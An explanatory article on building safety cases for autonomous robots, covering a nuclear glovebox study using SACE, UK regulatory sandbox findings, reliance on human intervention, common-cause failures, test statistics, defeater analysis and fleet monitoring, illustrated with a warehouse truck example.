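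The team used a real modified glovebox with two robot arms, built to test remote processing of low-activity samples. They then designed, only on paper, an AI image-recognition system for it, trained on pictures that people had labelled, with wide-angle cameras on the box and a close-up camera on the arm. This let them examine a realistic design without putting anyone at risk.

The team compared several approaches and chose SACE because it was independent of any one industry and fitted existing safety practice. They then listed the points at which the robot would have to make a decision, and looked for harm that could follow if its model of the situation was wrong. For instance, an arm carrying an object might continue along its path when its own mounting frame is in the way, and the collision could breach the container. The team therefore required the arm to keep a safe distance from the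 frame. The arm might also grasp a radioactive object with the wrong tool and spread contamination, so the robot must check that the right tool is attached. Neither requirement relies on an operator to notice the mistake.

The work was harder than the team had expected. The full range of tasks produced so many scenarios that they limited the study to four tasks: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. Small changes to either the operating conditions or the list of scenarios forced them to rewrite the other. At the time of writing, they had finished the first two stages and begun drawing up requirements for the third, and they estimated that the project was about 40 per cent complete. They expected a safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety.

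They also found no specific guidance on validating the output of each stage, so they relied on peer review to judge whether the analysis of decisions was complete. SACE does suggest checking scenarios through expert review, simulation and field data. These checks can reveal missing scenarios but cannot prove that the set is complete.

Mulvana and colleagues conclude that a team cannot apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the analysis shapes the design. Yet they began with existing arms and a glovebox, and they doubt that many nuclear robots will be designed from scratch. A company that adds autonomy to trucks it already owns has the same problem. Another of their lessons is easier to apply. In many cases the team realised that fixed, pre-programmed behaviour could replace an autonomous decision, which left one less decision to defend in the safety case.

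Two of the paper's six authors also helped write SACE, so the paper is not an independent test of the method, although it reports the difficulties openly.

### What the UK regulators concluded in 2023

The glovebox also went through a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and industry work through a proposal before anyone applies to use it. The results appear in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, by the Environment Agency and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. The participants considered two ways of using the robot. In one, a person drives the arms remotely while the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the robot works by itself and a person supervises from a distance.

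The group did not think it was currently possible to give a failure rate for the AI component. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the report advises users to set the AI's probability of failure to 1, which means assuming that it will fail. The rest of the system must then keep people safe. For autonomous operation, the group mainly proposed replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. It also suggested checking each movement with a system that contains no AI.

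In the earlier truck example, a scanner system and a second device that failed independently would both fail once in 100,000 encounters. If the second device is a camera that uses machine learning, this rule would set its failure probability to 1, and the company could claim only the scanner system's own failure rate of one in 1,000. The company may still fit the camera, which may well prevent injuries, but the safety case cannot depend on it.

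The report gives human oversight a narrow role. Operators should have to act only if the AI fails, and by then the system should have put itself into a safe state and left them enough time for an informed decision. The safety case can therefore take credit for people recovering from a failure that the system has already contained, but not for people stopping a moving arm. By that standard, it is acceptable for a truck to stop itself and then call the supervisor, while her remote stop of a moving truck would earn little or no credit.

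### What the 2026 sandbox added

The next sandbox, described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), moved from the glovebox to AI that inspects X-ray images of welds and AI that helps to classify nuclear waste. The role left to people differs between these applications.

The AI would sort weld images into "cleared" and "with unacceptable defect". A qualified radiographer would review every image in the second group but only a sample of the cleared ones. This is better at catching false alarms than missed defects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show serious defects and the AI finds 90 per cent of them, the detection rate the project aims for. Two images with serious defects would then be cleared. If the radiographer checks one cleared image in twenty, the chance of seeing either of them is only about 10 per cent. A safety case that described this as "human review of the AI's results" would greatly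 overstate the chance of a human catching a defect the AI missed.

For waste sludge, the AI would estimate how runny it is, and qualified staff would decide how much to put in each container. For sorting solid waste, the AI would pick out certain items in place of an operator, and a separate radiation detector without AI would check them. The AI's detection performance in sorting is currently about 80 per cent, while the existing manual process, which also uses radiation checks, sends nothing to the wrong place.

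ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it had limited information. It warned that human overseers may lose concentration, tire, struggle with urgent handovers and lose skills over time. Neither sandbox report is a formal regulatory position. In both, the people whose actions count towards the safety case have time to think, but the truck supervisor often does not.

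A companion study for the regulator by the safety consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), sets out three ways to justify an AI component that may fail: the failure is harmless, something else prevents the harm, or the AI removes greater risks than it adds. Adelard expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses where all possible behaviour is safe or is bounded by an outside constraint, such as a robot in an enclosed space. A strong enough glovebox meets that condition, but a warehouse with human packers meets it only as far as speed limits and independent stops constrain the robots.

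### Credit for a human who cannot act

A safety case can also depend on an unstated assumption that a person will intervene. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how this happens with cars. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and its controllability, meaning whether a driver could prevent the harm. If a competent driver could cope with a failed part, the part does not need to be so reliable. When a company removes the driver, the lower requirement stays in the paperwork even though it depended on having a driver.

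A car's safety analysis may rely on the driver to, for example, press hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, keep control after a tyre bursts, or stop by starlight after the headlights go out. The supplier of a self-driving kit may never have seen that analysis. *Controllability and Driving Automation* reports that classifying risk without assuming human intervention leads to strict reliability requirements.

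Suppose the warehouse trucks were converted from driven tow tractors. The brake maker accepted 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour because a driver would feel the pedal soften and stop using the vehicle. With these brakes and the same scanner and safety logic as before, the stop function fails dangerously at a rate of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only performance level c. Across 200 trucks, the expected number of dangerous failures rises from 0.6 to 2.7 a year.

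Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining or reconstructing every such assumption, then showing that the automation can do what the driver did. If the records are missing, they advise a fresh analysis of failures and treating defects reported on similar vehicles as credible. The truck maker should also check its own ratings, because ISO 13849-1 allows performance level d instead of e if people can usually step aside, but packers in a narrow aisle often cannot.

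A safety case cannot take the same credit for a remote supervisor's ability to intervene as it did for a driver's. A remote supervisor cannot feel the brake pedal go soft, as a driver could. Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that people are needed to recover from unusual situations and will make mistakes, especially as remote operators under time pressure.

### Protections that share a cause

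In an earlier calculation, having a supervisor back up the scanners cut expected collisions from 1 to 0.19 a year, assuming that she and the scanners fail independently.

But suppose her alerts come from the same scanner. When it misses a pedestrian, the truck does not stop and she gets no alert. She will almost certainly fail to stop the truck herself, so the expected number of collisions returns to about one a year. Similarly, in Tempe, the software that failed to brake should also have warned the operator.

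A shared cause of failure does the most damage where the safety case relies on either of two protections working, because one is supposed to work when the other fails. It matters less within the chain from noticing a problem to stopping the robot, where any single failure already defeats the intervention. Under SACE, engineers should look for common causes throughout development. For the warehouse, they could list the power supply, network, sensors, software and staff behind each protection and mark anything that appears more than once. Ceiling cameras with their own power and software would give the supervisor a separate source of alerts, but smoke or a building-wide power cut might still disable everything.

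### How much a clean test record proves

Test results can look more convincing than they are. Suppose a protection fails with probability *p* each time someone tests it, and the tests are independent. The chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

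*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A scanner that stops the robot in all of 100 tests with a dummy could still miss almost one person in 33. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000, the maker needs 3,000 tests without a failure. A scanner that only just meets that claim would have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, while one ten times better would do so about three times in four. If one test fails, the maker needs roughly 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

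The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Rolling the same dummy into the same aisle 3,000 times provides little evidence about how the robot would respond to a kneeling fitter or a child. Changing the software can make earlier results irrelevant. Adelard warns that retraining a learned model can change its behaviour in places that seem unrelated to the new data. ONR accepts that not every change requires complete retesting, but expects a way to decide which ones do.

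Driverless cars face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites a 2016 paper that calculated how many miles of driving would provide clear statistical evidence of reliability, and concludes from it that other measures are needed. For the trucks, these could include testing each part, analysing the braking formula and deliberately introducing faults. Such measures make a claim about rare events more plausible by showing how the protection works, but someone must still judge how much support they add.

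### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

People who write a safety case usually want the robot to go into service. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning and lists confirmation bias, overconfidence and groupthink among the dangers. A team that expects the supervisor to respond in time may test her during quiet hours and treat a slow response as a fault in the test.

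One remedy is to search for defeaters, facts or conditions that would undermine a claim. The last column of the fleet's table is a start on that search. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes earlier work suggesting that a systematic search may counteract confirmation bias, but adds that finding defeaters is laborious and that the analysts can be biased too.

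Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently. They propose a standard card that answers six questions. For the shared scanner, it might read:

- What: the supervisor gets no alert when the scanner misses a person. A reviewer found this by tracing where each alert comes from.
- Who: an engineer from outside the project, with experience of safety sensors.
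- When: in the review before the first trucks entered service.
- Where: every truck whose alerts depend on its scanner.
- Why: the expected number of collisions is about one a year, not 0.19.
- How: install separate ceiling cameras, and give the supervisor no credit for pedestrians until tests show that the cameras work. Review this whenever the cameras or racks change.

Gohar and colleagues also propose keeping a record of the defeaters a team rejects and its reasons, so that a later reviewer can disagree. They tried the cards on only two example systems and have not yet tested whether they help engineers find more problems. The cards also cannot prevent a team from recording weak objections that it can easily answer.

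That is a reason to have outsiders raise the objections. Mulvana and colleagues suggest that a panel of independent assessors, with members from the customer and the regulator, check each stage of SACE. The customer may want the robot as much as the maker does, so the panel also needs someone who loses nothing if the panel says no. European law requires no outside assessment for most trucks, so the company would have to arrange this itself. It should let the assessors choose some of the tests and their timing.

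### Checking the case against the fleet in service

The final protection against a mistaken safety case is to keep comparing its predictions with what happens. The company predicts 0.6 dangerous failures of the stop function a year across 200 trucks. If that rate is right, two or more failures would occur in about one year in eight, so two in one year would be unremarkable. Three or more would occur in only about one year in forty, so the company could set three failures in a year as the threshold at which it must reopen the case. It should write that threshold down before the trucks start work, so that nobody can choose it to excuse a bad year.

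Waiting for failures is slow and leaves people at risk in the meantime. Earlier signs include longer stopping distances in the monthly tests, slower responses from the supervisor, and more entries through gates that register as closed. Any of these can undermine a subclaim before someone gets hurt.

The fleet can also begin under stricter limits. Both sandbox reports support introducing AI in phases, and ONR suggests relaxing controls only as experience shows that they are stricter than necessary. The company might start with five trucks per supervisor, all limited to 1 m/s, and add more only after she has passed her response tests with each new number of trucks. Two hundred trucks running 6,000 hours a year would take two and a half years to accumulate the 3 million failure-free hours that level d requires. At the same rate, five trucks would take a century, so the safety case in the early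 phase has to rely on low speed and physical separation.
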